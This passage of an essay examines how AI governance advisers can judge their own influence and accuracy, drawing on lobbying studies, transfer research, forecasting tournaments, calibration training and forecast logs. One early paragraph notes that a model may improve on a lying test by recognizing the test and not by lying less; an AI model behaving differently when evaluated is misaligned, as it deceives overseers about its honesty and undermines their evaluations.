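Advisers can also check which questions regulators ask, because the questions are written down. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel describes working on the questions for the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme under which AI companies report on their safety practices. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which Charbel co-founded, pushed for questions about whistleblower protection and about when a risk becomes unreasonable. Anyone can see whether the final version includes such questions, but not whether having to answer them changes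 how companies behave.

Feedback on a law's effects is slow and hard to interpret. Suppose New York's regulators receive 20 incident reports in 2027 and 40 in 2028. AI may have become more dangerous, or companies may have become more honest about reporting. An adviser could point to either explanation, whether they had supported the law or opposed it.

Much AI governance work aims to prevent a catastrophe, but advisers may never get usable feedback on whether it does, because years without a disaster are little evidence that a law helped. So even long experience doesn't train anyone's intuition about which laws prevent disasters that have never happened.

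In machine learning, the task with the best feedback is raising a score on a fixed test. Even there, practice doesn't guarantee good predictions. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting which of two published ideas would score higher. Their quick feedback had mostly been about their own experiments, so they may have learned to fix a failing method without learning to predict how someone else's would do.

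It usually takes years to learn whether a research direction mattered. By then a researcher has tried only a few directions, and other people's work has affected how each turned out. A senior researcher's intuition about what the field should study next is therefore more like a policy adviser's intuition about a law than a judgment about the next training run.

Alignment research often has no agreed measure of success. A model may do better on a test for lying because it lies less, or because it has learned to recognize the test. Researchers can look for signs that it recognizes the test, but they mainly want to know how later, more capable systems will behave, and they can't test those yet. They could spend years getting better at raising alignment scores without getting better at judging whether a system is safe.

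### Politeness, applause and momentum

Slow feedback leaves people ignorant, but some feedback in advocacy is worse than none because it rewards the wrong things. Lawmakers are usually polite, and García Martínez warns in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that they won't tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. Advisers should therefore ignore praise, García Martínez argues, and count actions such as an introduction to a colleague. About one in three lawmakers in those early meetings publicly supported ControlAI's campaign.

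Praise from allies is even less informative. Charbel says that when CeSIA checked who liked its LinkedIn posts, the vast majority were already in its own community. Only direct messages had reached policymakers. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel proposes judging AI governance work by "minds moved" instead of clever papers. This measure is closer to the goal than counting likes, but an adviser still has to find out who changed their minds and why.

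Actions can be misleading as well. One in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers ControlAI briefed became supporters, which is about two dozen. As the number of briefings then doubled, the number of supporters roughly quadrupled. ControlAI's pitch may have improved, but García Martínez also says that after 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and that deepfake scandals had made MPs take AI more seriously. A worse pitch might have done nearly as well by then. An adviser who credits the pitch could be disappointed when using it in a country where nobody has signed.

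Getting a signature is also several steps removed from making the world safer. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes an amendment on catastrophic AI risk co-sponsored by 11 MPs, two of whom had signed the campaign. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the evaluation appeared.

### Access, influence and credit

Officials keep inviting advisers who are useful to them. Charbel recommends becoming a "useful assistant" who helps with whatever an official is working on that month, and raising larger concerns once the official trusts the adviser. This may well be a good tactic, especially in France, where by Charbel's account only a few people in the executive branch matter for AI policy. But an adviser who never says anything unwelcome will also keep getting invited, so advisers can't tell from the invitations whether their advice is any good.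 Charbel acknowledges the danger of becoming a sycophant. A commenter on the post added that invisible work has "no correction loop", because outsiders can't criticize advice they never see.

Seeing one's own words in an official document may be weaker evidence of influence than it feels. According to Charbel, Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks officials adopt wording they already found acceptable. If Alfour is right, an adviser who tries to maximize such citations will gradually learn to recommend what officials were going to do anyway.

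Access can help, however. Logeart (2025) compared similar organizations that lobby the European Union and found that those with access to policymakers were more likely to get what they wanted, particularly if they had more meetings or met more senior officials. Logeart then used changes of personnel to investigate why. Personal connections seemed to matter more than the information the lobbyists supplied, their knowledge of the institutions or the quality of the organization. An adviser who succeeds because an official is an old colleague may therefore wrongly credit the argument, and find that it fails if the official leaves after the next election.

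Lobbyists also seem to misjudge how much they have achieved. In *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, Lyons, McKay and Reifler compared old interviews with 776 American lobbyists about 77 policy proposals with what became of each proposal. Lobbyists said they had achieved most or all of their objectives 69% of the time when their side had got its way, and 32% of the time when it hadn't. Of the lobbyists who took a clear position, 55% were on the side that got its way. By these figures, the share was 72% among those who also claimed success. Some of the claims after a defeat may be fair, since a lobbyist who fails to stop a bill may have weakened it.

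Lobbyists with high incomes, experience in Congress or a home near Washington exaggerated their success the most, while those who worked for public interest groups tended to underrate theirs. In the University of Exeter's *Higher earning “elite” political lobbyists overstate their own achievements, study shows*, McKay says there was no observable link between lobbyists' income and their success. A new adviser might easily choose the wrong mentor. Asking others who is influential may not help much, because Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) found in *Lobbying Influence* that who seemed influential in Swiss energy policy depended heavily on whether they measured influence by outcomes, reputation or self-assessment.

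People can draw the wrong lesson from even an accurate count of their wins and losses, because most attempts to change policy fail. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Suppose two equally skilled lobbyists work on the same 100 randomly chosen state AI bills, one supporting them and the other opposing them. At the 2025 rate, 12 would pass and 88 would fail without either lobbyist doing anything. The opponent would feel highly skilled, and the supporter might give up.

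The supporter may also be counting too early. Baumgartner and colleagues, quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute, report that policy had changed on significantly more of their issues after four years than after two. Teles and Schmitt describe two much longer American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. Advocates in both spent years building coalitions and winning over businesses. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Yet someone who worked only on the health care campaign would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the strategy from someone who worked only on the climate campaign.

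*Evaluation of public policy advocacy* argues that assessing advocacy is no harder than assessing other development work, and that evaluators can track early signs of progress and report back while a campaign is still running. Teles and Schmitt worry that such signs can mislead. A small law may look like a step toward a larger one, but it can also convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or prompt opponents to organize against the next bill. Early signs are good evidence that an adviser can explain an idea or get a clause adopted. But for a first law on frontier AI audits, nobody yet knows which early signs are associated with fewer accidents.

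## Whether technical skill carries over to policy judgment

Fast, clear feedback may give machine learning researchers reliable intuitions about their own experiments. But legislators also ask them which laws to pass, and some researchers take governance jobs. Whether their skill helps them judge policy depends on what psychologists call transfer, which means applying what was learned in one setting to another.

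### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between similar settings, from far transfer, between dissimilar ones. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes a 1941 near-transfer experiment in which boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. Light bends at the water's surface, so the target was not where it appeared to be. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had first heard an explanation of this effect needed fewer shots than the others to hit it again.

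Skill can fail to carry over even between problems with the same solution. In an experiment published in 1980, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying logic. Brazilian children who could work out prices while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't do similar sums on paper at school.

Meta-analyses of training programs are even less encouraging about far transfer. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of memory training, chess, music and video games. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but none of the programs had an effect on dissimilar abilities once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and the selective publication of good results. Most of the programs were short and the learners weren't professionals, so this is only indirect evidence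 about a scientist with ten years' experience.

Samuel Wineburg found that historians' skill partly carried over to subjects outside their specialty. He asked historians and high school students to explain a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still beat the students because they knew to ask who had written each document and why. An AI researcher reading a company's safety report is probably in a similar position to the historians of other subjects, but guessing how a committee chair will react to the report is a much less familiar task.

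People can also apply a familiar method to a problem it doesn't fit. In one study, middle school students read that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and had to say how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. A researcher used to fixed tests may make a subtler version of this mistake when judging a law, by forgetting that companies will change their behavior in response.

### Judges' political bias inside and outside the law

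Professional training may also protect people from bias, but only in their own field. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two legal problems to American state judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public. Participants had to decide whether someone had broken an ambiguously worded law.

Each of the two problems had two versions, and the differences between them did not affect what the laws meant. In one problem, the law banned leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence who meant to drink it themselves. In the other problem,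 a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning center that, depending on the version, either gave out information about abortion services or counseled women against abortion.

People's values affected the public's verdicts a good deal. Among people who favored clear authority and individual responsibility, 77% ruled against the aid workers but only 41% ruled against the construction workers. Among people who favored equality and collective responsibility, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. The table shows how much more likely each group was to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, averaged over both problems.

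| Group | People | Effect of values (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' estimated effect of −5 points is indistinguishable from zero. Their results were about 20 times as likely if values had no effect as if values had an effect of 10 points, but only about three times as likely as if the effect was 5 points. So the experiment is stronger evidence against a large bias than against a small one. The students' result is too imprecise to tell whether they were less biased than the public.

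The participants also rated the seriousness of risks such as climate change and marijuana legalization. On these questions, judges and lawyers with different values disagreed in much the same way as members of the public. This makes it unlikely that the judges and lawyers were simply more impartial to begin with. Kahan and colleagues think that legal training and experience teach people to notice the legally relevant features of a case, and that this skill doesn't help with other subjects.

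The experiment measured resistance to one kind of bias, not accuracy. Most judges agreed on a verdict in each problem, but both laws were ambiguous, so the verdicts couldn't be scored as right or wrong. Kahan and colleagues suggest that climate scientists may be similarly protected from this bias when they judge evidence in their own field, but acknowledge that only a study of scientists could show this. If AI researchers are like the judges, their politics will affect their views on regulation more than their views on whether a training method works. A legislator can't assume that a researcher who judges experiments fairly will also judge bills fairly.

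### Epistemic trespassing

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in fields where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for diseases including cancer. Medical researchers tested the claims and found the treatment didn't work.

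Ballantyne thinks that less obvious trespassing is common because many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field. He calls these "hybridized" questions. Whether a state should require audits of AI developers is clearly one, since the answer depends on computer science, law, economics and knowledge of the state's agencies. An expert in one of these fields who knows that the others matter has a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defense. Ballantyne considers three:

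- The other field has no relevant evidence or skills. This is true of astrology, but outsiders are bad at telling which fields are worthless.
- The expert's own evidence settles the question. If it did, it would be odd for informed people to go on arguing about it.
- The expert's skills transfer. The expert usually has no record in the new field to show that they do, and often lacks the background knowledge to apply them. "Consider both sides" is little help to somebody who doesn't know what the other side's best argument is.

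He objects to experts holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, not to their investigating those questions. Experts can learn the other field, stick to narrower questions their own field can answer, or work with someone from the other field who can check their conclusions.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne considers the harms of trespassing without asking whether it has systematic benefits. The Supreme Court model that beat the legal experts is a good example of a benefit. But law professors helped build it, so it is also an example of the collaboration Ballantyne recommends.

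Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognize, but that to justify trespassing, they must also know when to defer and to whom. For example, an AI researcher might reasonably challenge a policy expert's reading of a test result, but should take the expert's view of an agency's legal powers very seriously.

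Neither side of this debate has counted how often outsiders turn out to be right. Pauling and the successful outsiders are remembered for how their cases turned out, so they are weak evidence of how outsiders usually do. Scored forecasts are better evidence. In Tetlock's 2005 study, specialists forecasting in their own field did about as well as professionals from other fields.

### AI specialists and generalist forecasters

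The Forecasting Research Institute has run a similar comparison on AI and other global risks. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the scores.

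Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat "the trend continues".

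On AI progress, the specialists did better. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
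| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. But these four results are far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models drove them all. The institute also combines all the specialists into a single figure, though some may have worked on risks other than AI.

The specialists' advantage may partly come from expecting technology in general to advance quickly. That expectation made them less accurate about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 320,000 tons, and the actual figure was 10,000. A legislator who concluded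 from the AI results that whoever predicts the fastest change is most reliable would have been misled about climate technology.

Accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost unrelated to participants' views on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so short-term accuracy alone can't show who is right about long-term risks.

The tournament's results don't include a separate score for policy experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, could eventually produce one. *Wave 2* (2025) of the panel reports answers to the same questions from 58 superforecasters and four groups of experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks. Most of the panel's questions are about events years away, so it will take time to find out which group is the most accurate.

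The panel's experts may also have underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alexander reports that AI solved one in 2026. If the yearly chance was constant, 60% by the end of 2040 implies only about a 7% chance by the end of 2026. The experts may not have assumed a constant chance, and one early success can't show that their forecast was wrong, but it points in the same direction as the tournament results.

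Superforecasters may no longer be more cautious than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, but nobody can score those answers yet.

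Even if AI specialists clearly outperformed others on such questions, they would be doing so in their own field. Predicting a test score requires no knowledge of legislatures, so success at it is little evidence of how well they would predict a law's effects.

### A law with a compute threshold

Consider a law that applies only to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier developers. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total is called training compute. For an ordinary language model, researchers estimate the main part of it like this:

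Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold, so the law applies.

A technical adviser can explain what this number leaves out. For example, many models get further training after the main run, so the drafters have to decide whether to count it. The adviser can also work out how large a project must be to reach the threshold. A company with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

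Technical knowledge also helps people estimate how quickly the threshold will go out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company could use a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, to match a model that had only just crossed the threshold. The law wouldn't apply to the new model. Researchers can measure the past rate of improvement, but the tournament results are a reason to be careful about their forecasts.

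How companies will respond is a different kind of question. A company might stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one. A researcher can say whether these methods would work and how much ability the model would lose. Whether a company would use them depends on the cost of complying, how its lawyers read the law and what its customers would think. Someone who has watched companies respond to other regulations may predict that better, even without knowing how to train a model.

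To enforce a rule, an agency needs the legal power to demand records, staff who can understand them, and enough money and political support to take a large company to court. A researcher can know how to calculate training compute without knowing whether a particular agency has any of these.

Ballantyne's advice to answer narrower questions works well here. A researcher can say, "If the agency gets the company's chip records, there is a 90% chance that it will detect an unreported training run." A former official might estimate a 30% chance that the agency gets the records. If it can't detect the run any other way, the overall chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. A researcher who took the agency's access for granted would tell the legislator that the chance is 90%.

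## Training calibration and keeping a track record

The researcher's 90% and the official's 30% help the legislator only if both can turn a belief into a sensible probability. People can learn some of this skill quickly. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran experiments on its volunteers during the forecasting tournament it won.

### What an hour of training did

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two seasons. At the start of the first season, the project randomly assigned volunteers to a 45-minute lesson on probability, a similar lesson on scenarios, or no lesson. The probability lesson taught people to start from base rates, to average estimates from several models, polls or panels, and to watch for overconfidence. The scenario lesson taught people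 to imagine more possible futures, but also to avoid predicting too much change or letting probabilities add up to more than 100%.

The project repeated the experiment in all four seasons, with lessons that never took more than an hour. The table shows average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. For the first season, the "trained" column shows scores for people who took the probability lesson, though those who took the scenario lesson scored equally well.

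| Season | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The gains of 6% to 12% are modest but large for an hour's work. Trained forecasters were ahead at both the beginning and the end of each season, so the benefit lasted most of a year. Returning volunteers stayed in the same group, so the later seasons don't show how long the benefit of a single lesson would have lasted.

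Experience without training seems to have helped much less. Among untrained forecasters in the second season, newcomers and those who had already forecast for a year both scored 0.39, even though the returning forecasters had been able to see their scores and rankings throughout the first season. Perhaps people can learn from a score how wrong they were, but not which clue misled them.

In the fourth season, trained forecasters recorded which of the lesson's principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar past cases were more accurate. Using principles about politics, such as studying what powerful people want and how institutions behave, was not linked to greater accuracy. This is only a correlation, and people may have looked for past cases mainly when such cases were easy to find.

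*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* disputes the main result. It reanalyzes the first two seasons using a statistical model of each person's underlying ability, and finds that the effects of training and teamwork shrink, disappear or even reverse after adjusting for other variables. Mellers and colleagues had found that both effects remained after adjusting for how early people first answered a question and how often they updated. Such adjustments can hide a real benefit if they remove the effect of a good habit that the lesson taught, but they can also reveal that an apparent benefit isn't real if trained people only got better at choosing when to answer. The random assignment is good evidence that the lesson improved scores, but it's less clear that the lesson improved judgment.

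### Where the superforecasters' lead came from

After each season, the project invited the most accurate 2% of its forecasters to become "superforecasters" and work together in elite teams. The next table compares them with other volunteers in the second season, on questions open for at least a month (again on the 0-to-2 scale).

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
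| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, superforecasters scored 0.20 better than untrained people working alone. Trained people in ordinary teams scored 0.11 better than that same group, so training and ordinary teamwork could account for about half of the superforecasters' lead. Teamwork helped more than training did. Team members shared news and questioned one another's reasons, and members who commented more tended to be more accurate.

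The other half of the lead came from selecting good forecasters, from whatever the elite teams added, or from both. The project can't separate these effects because it put all 60 of the first season's top performers into elite teams. To measure the effect of selection alone, it would have needed to have some of them work by themselves.

Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. If a group is two standard deviations better than average one year, we would expect it to be roughly 1.3 standard deviations better the next (0.65 × 2), because some of its success was luck. But Mellers (2015) reports in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that the superforecasters did not fall back toward the average in either of the two following years. The elite teams, or the extra effort that came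 with being named a superforecaster, probably made up the difference. If so, an organization that hires people with good records and then leaves them to work alone should expect to lose part of their advantage.

### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts

According to Kokotajlo, the Good Judgment Project did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market in which professional analysts with classified information traded. This evidence is narrower than the common claim that superforecasters beat such analysts.

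The project made its official forecasts with software that averaged many people's forecasts and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. *Forecasting tournaments* lists this software as one of four reasons for the project's success, along with training, incentives in teams and markets, and the elite teams. A market instead combines opinions through trading. The comparison was therefore between two groups of people who also used different methods, so it can't show how one superforecaster would do against one analyst on a country the analyst has studied for years.

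The superforecasters also beat the project's own volunteer prediction market, by about the same margin as they beat the analysts' market. This suggests that their lead over the analysts' market may have had more to do with markets than with analysts. It also suggests that secret information gave the analysts' market little or no advantage over the volunteers' market, which is surprising. But these results don't show that a legislator can replace specialists with clever generalists.

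### Two minutes of information about overconfidence

The project's volunteers had chosen to spend months forecasting. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman tested 1,894 military officers and civilian national security officials, most of whom had never had this kind of feedback. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at four military colleges. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

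| Chance officials gave | How often the statements were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

(Friedman's introduction gives 58% for the third row.) Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About 68% of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything, and 96% would have scored better by being less certain about every statement. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online to take one of the same surveys.

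They were also too ready to believe whatever a question suggested. Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 pairs like this, they added up to 110%. An adviser who asks only "Will this bill backfire?" may therefore get a higher estimate than one who also asks "Will it work as intended?"

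Friedman then tested a remedy that took about two minutes. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short explanation that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a graph of the results. Their average Brier score was 0.274 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who hadn't read it. This was a clear improvement, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

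About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. On average, the untrained officials' answers were 28 percentage points away from 50%, and the trained officials' answers were 23 points away. So the two minutes of training probably taught officials little about which statements were true. Caution alone can still help a lot. If statements that an official calls 90% likely are true 57% of the time, lowering those answers to 60% improves their average score from 0.354 to 0.246.

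The study has several limitations. The officials were answering a survey, and would presumably take more care over a real decision. Only about 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, and the rest were about current facts, although the officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted. Friedman also suggests that officials on a course may be unusually willing to take advice.

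Friedman advises officials to treat things that seem likely as closer to 60% than 90%. This would have been bad advice for the Canadian intelligence analysts, whose reviewed forecasts were not confident enough. Advisers can't know whether to be more or less confident without a record of their own forecasts.

### A forecast log for AI governance

A forecast log is a list of predictions that an adviser writes down before the results are known. Here is an invented entry:

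| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will Bill 100 become law by 31 December 2027? |
| Base rate | 12%, from state AI bills in 2025 |
| Probability | 25%, given on 10 January 2027 |
| Reasons | The governor asked for the bill, but a similar one died in committee last year |
| Resolution | 31 December 2027, from the legislature's website |
| Score | 0.0625 if it fails, 0.5625 if it becomes law |

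The adviser can compare the forecast's score with the base rate's. A forecast at the base rate of 12% would score 0.0144 if the bill failed and 0.7744 if it became law. A forecast of 25% would score about 0.05 worse in the first case and 0.21 better in the second. Over many bills like this one, forecasts of 25% will beat the base rate only if more than 18.5% of the bills become law.

The reasons matter because the adviser can't work out what to change from a score alone. Suppose Bill 100 fails because the governor lost interest. That one failure isn't enough reason to give less weight to a governor's early support, but ten entries with the same reason might be.

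Writing a question that other people can score is often the hardest part. "The bill will backfire" has to become something like "If the bill passes, at least five of the state's twenty AI developers will leave by the end of 2028." If the bill fails, the adviser crosses out the entry.

The log also needs the date of every change. In the tournament, untrained teams scored 0.38 in a question's first week and 0.16 in its last, when they knew much more. An adviser who waits until the night before a vote will therefore look better than one who gave a useful warning in January. To deal with this, the tournament's organizers scored each person's latest forecast on every day after they first answered. A small office could instead compare forecasts that its advisers made on the same day.

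### How many entries a log needs

Suppose two advisers forecast the same questions, and one is truly better by 0.02 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. On any single question, the difference between their scores varies because of luck, with a standard deviation of 0.15. After n questions, the standard error (the typical error in the average difference) is 0.15/√n. For a gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, a common test for ruling out chance:

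n = (2 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 225

At 50 shared questions a year, this takes four and a half years. Even then, the better adviser has a 50% chance of passing the test, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. The last column shows roughly how many questions would raise that chance to 80%.

| True gap | Questions for two standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of seeing it |
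|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 225 | 450 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 73 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 18 |

These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Questions about state AI bills often aren't, since a federal ban on state AI laws could block dozens of bills at once, so advisers who mostly forecast bills would need more questions.

An hour of training also improved scores by about 0.02 in the tournament's first two seasons, once the scores are converted to this scale. The project could detect the gain because it averaged the scores of a hundred or more people in each group. A single adviser who takes the training probably won't see the benefit in their own log for years.

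Severe overconfidence shows up much sooner. If a well-calibrated adviser makes 20 separate forecasts of 90%, there is only about a 4% chance that 15 or fewer of the events will happen. For an adviser like the officials in Friedman's study, whose 90% statements were true 57% of the time, the chance is about 97%. So after a year of logging forecasts, an adviser may have enough evidence to know they should be less certain, but an employer would not have enough to choose between two good advisers.

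Practice questions with known answers give even faster feedback. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments* describes a calibration game that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned for its staff and later made public. Friedman found the same biases in judgments of facts and in forecasts, which is some reason to think such games measure a skill relevant to forecasting.

### Quicker measures and ways to cheat

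Atanasov and Himmelstein say that a tournament with enough resources should use 100 or more questions over six to nine months to find its best forecasters. This can be fewer than 225 questions because the best 2% of a large crowd are ahead by much more than 0.02. Atanasov and Himmelstein also review measures that work sooner, for organizations that can't wait.

The most promising method is a proxy score, which uses the group's average forecast in place of the outcome. If the group says 30% and an adviser says 60%, the adviser's proxy score is (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and lower is again better. The score can be calculated before the bill passes or fails. Among 515 of the project's forecasters, proxy scores on one set of questions had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on another set. Actual accuracy on the first set had a higher correlation, 0.74, but took months longer to measure.

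A proxy score is low for anyone who is right when the group is wrong. The best forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, so an adviser who expected the rapid progress of 2026 would have had a very low proxy score until the results came in. Proxy scores may be good enough to screen out careless forecasters, but they are a poor way to judge forecasters who disagree with the group.

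Other researchers are also trying to shorten the wait. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) present another scoring method in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* offers a one-hour test of general forecasting ability. A general test can't show whether someone understands a particular legislature, so it would be most useful for choosing among applicants who have no record yet.

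Advisers can raise their raw scores without skill by choosing easy questions. The project therefore compared each person with others who had answered the same question. It also gave anyone who skipped a question the group's median score, so that avoiding hard questions didn't help.

Prizes can also encourage advisers to exaggerate their confidence. If ten advisers honestly give an event a 50% chance, they all score 0.25. An adviser who says 100% has a 50% chance of scoring zero and beating everyone else. The Brier score rewards honesty when people want the best average score, but not when only the top scorer gets the job. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) presents contests that avoid this problem and extends the method to ranking and hiring forecasters. An office without such a system would do better to reward everyone who keeps an honest log than only the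 winner.

### Judgments that a log can't score

A log can't settle disagreements about values, and it can't score forecasts about the effects of a bill that the legislature rejected.

Rare disasters are the hardest case for AI governance. In 2022, the writer Nassim Taleb and his colleagues called superforecasting research a "masquerade", partly because they think tournaments are the wrong tool for judging extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the research was never meant to do that. The tournament deliberately used questions about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. But they concede that nobody had tested their methods on very rare events, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the methods to help less as events get rarer.

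They also argue that society can't prepare for every possible disaster, so people have to judge which ones are more likely, whether or not they admit to using probabilities. That's right, but the judgments may still be inaccurate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest forecasting smaller events that might give early warning of a disaster. For example, an AI adviser could log forecasts of whether a company will report a serious loss of control over one of its systems within a year. A good record on such questions would make the adviser worth listening to about the next incident. But the log would have no entries for checking the adviser's judgment of how much an incident raises the chance of a catastrophe.
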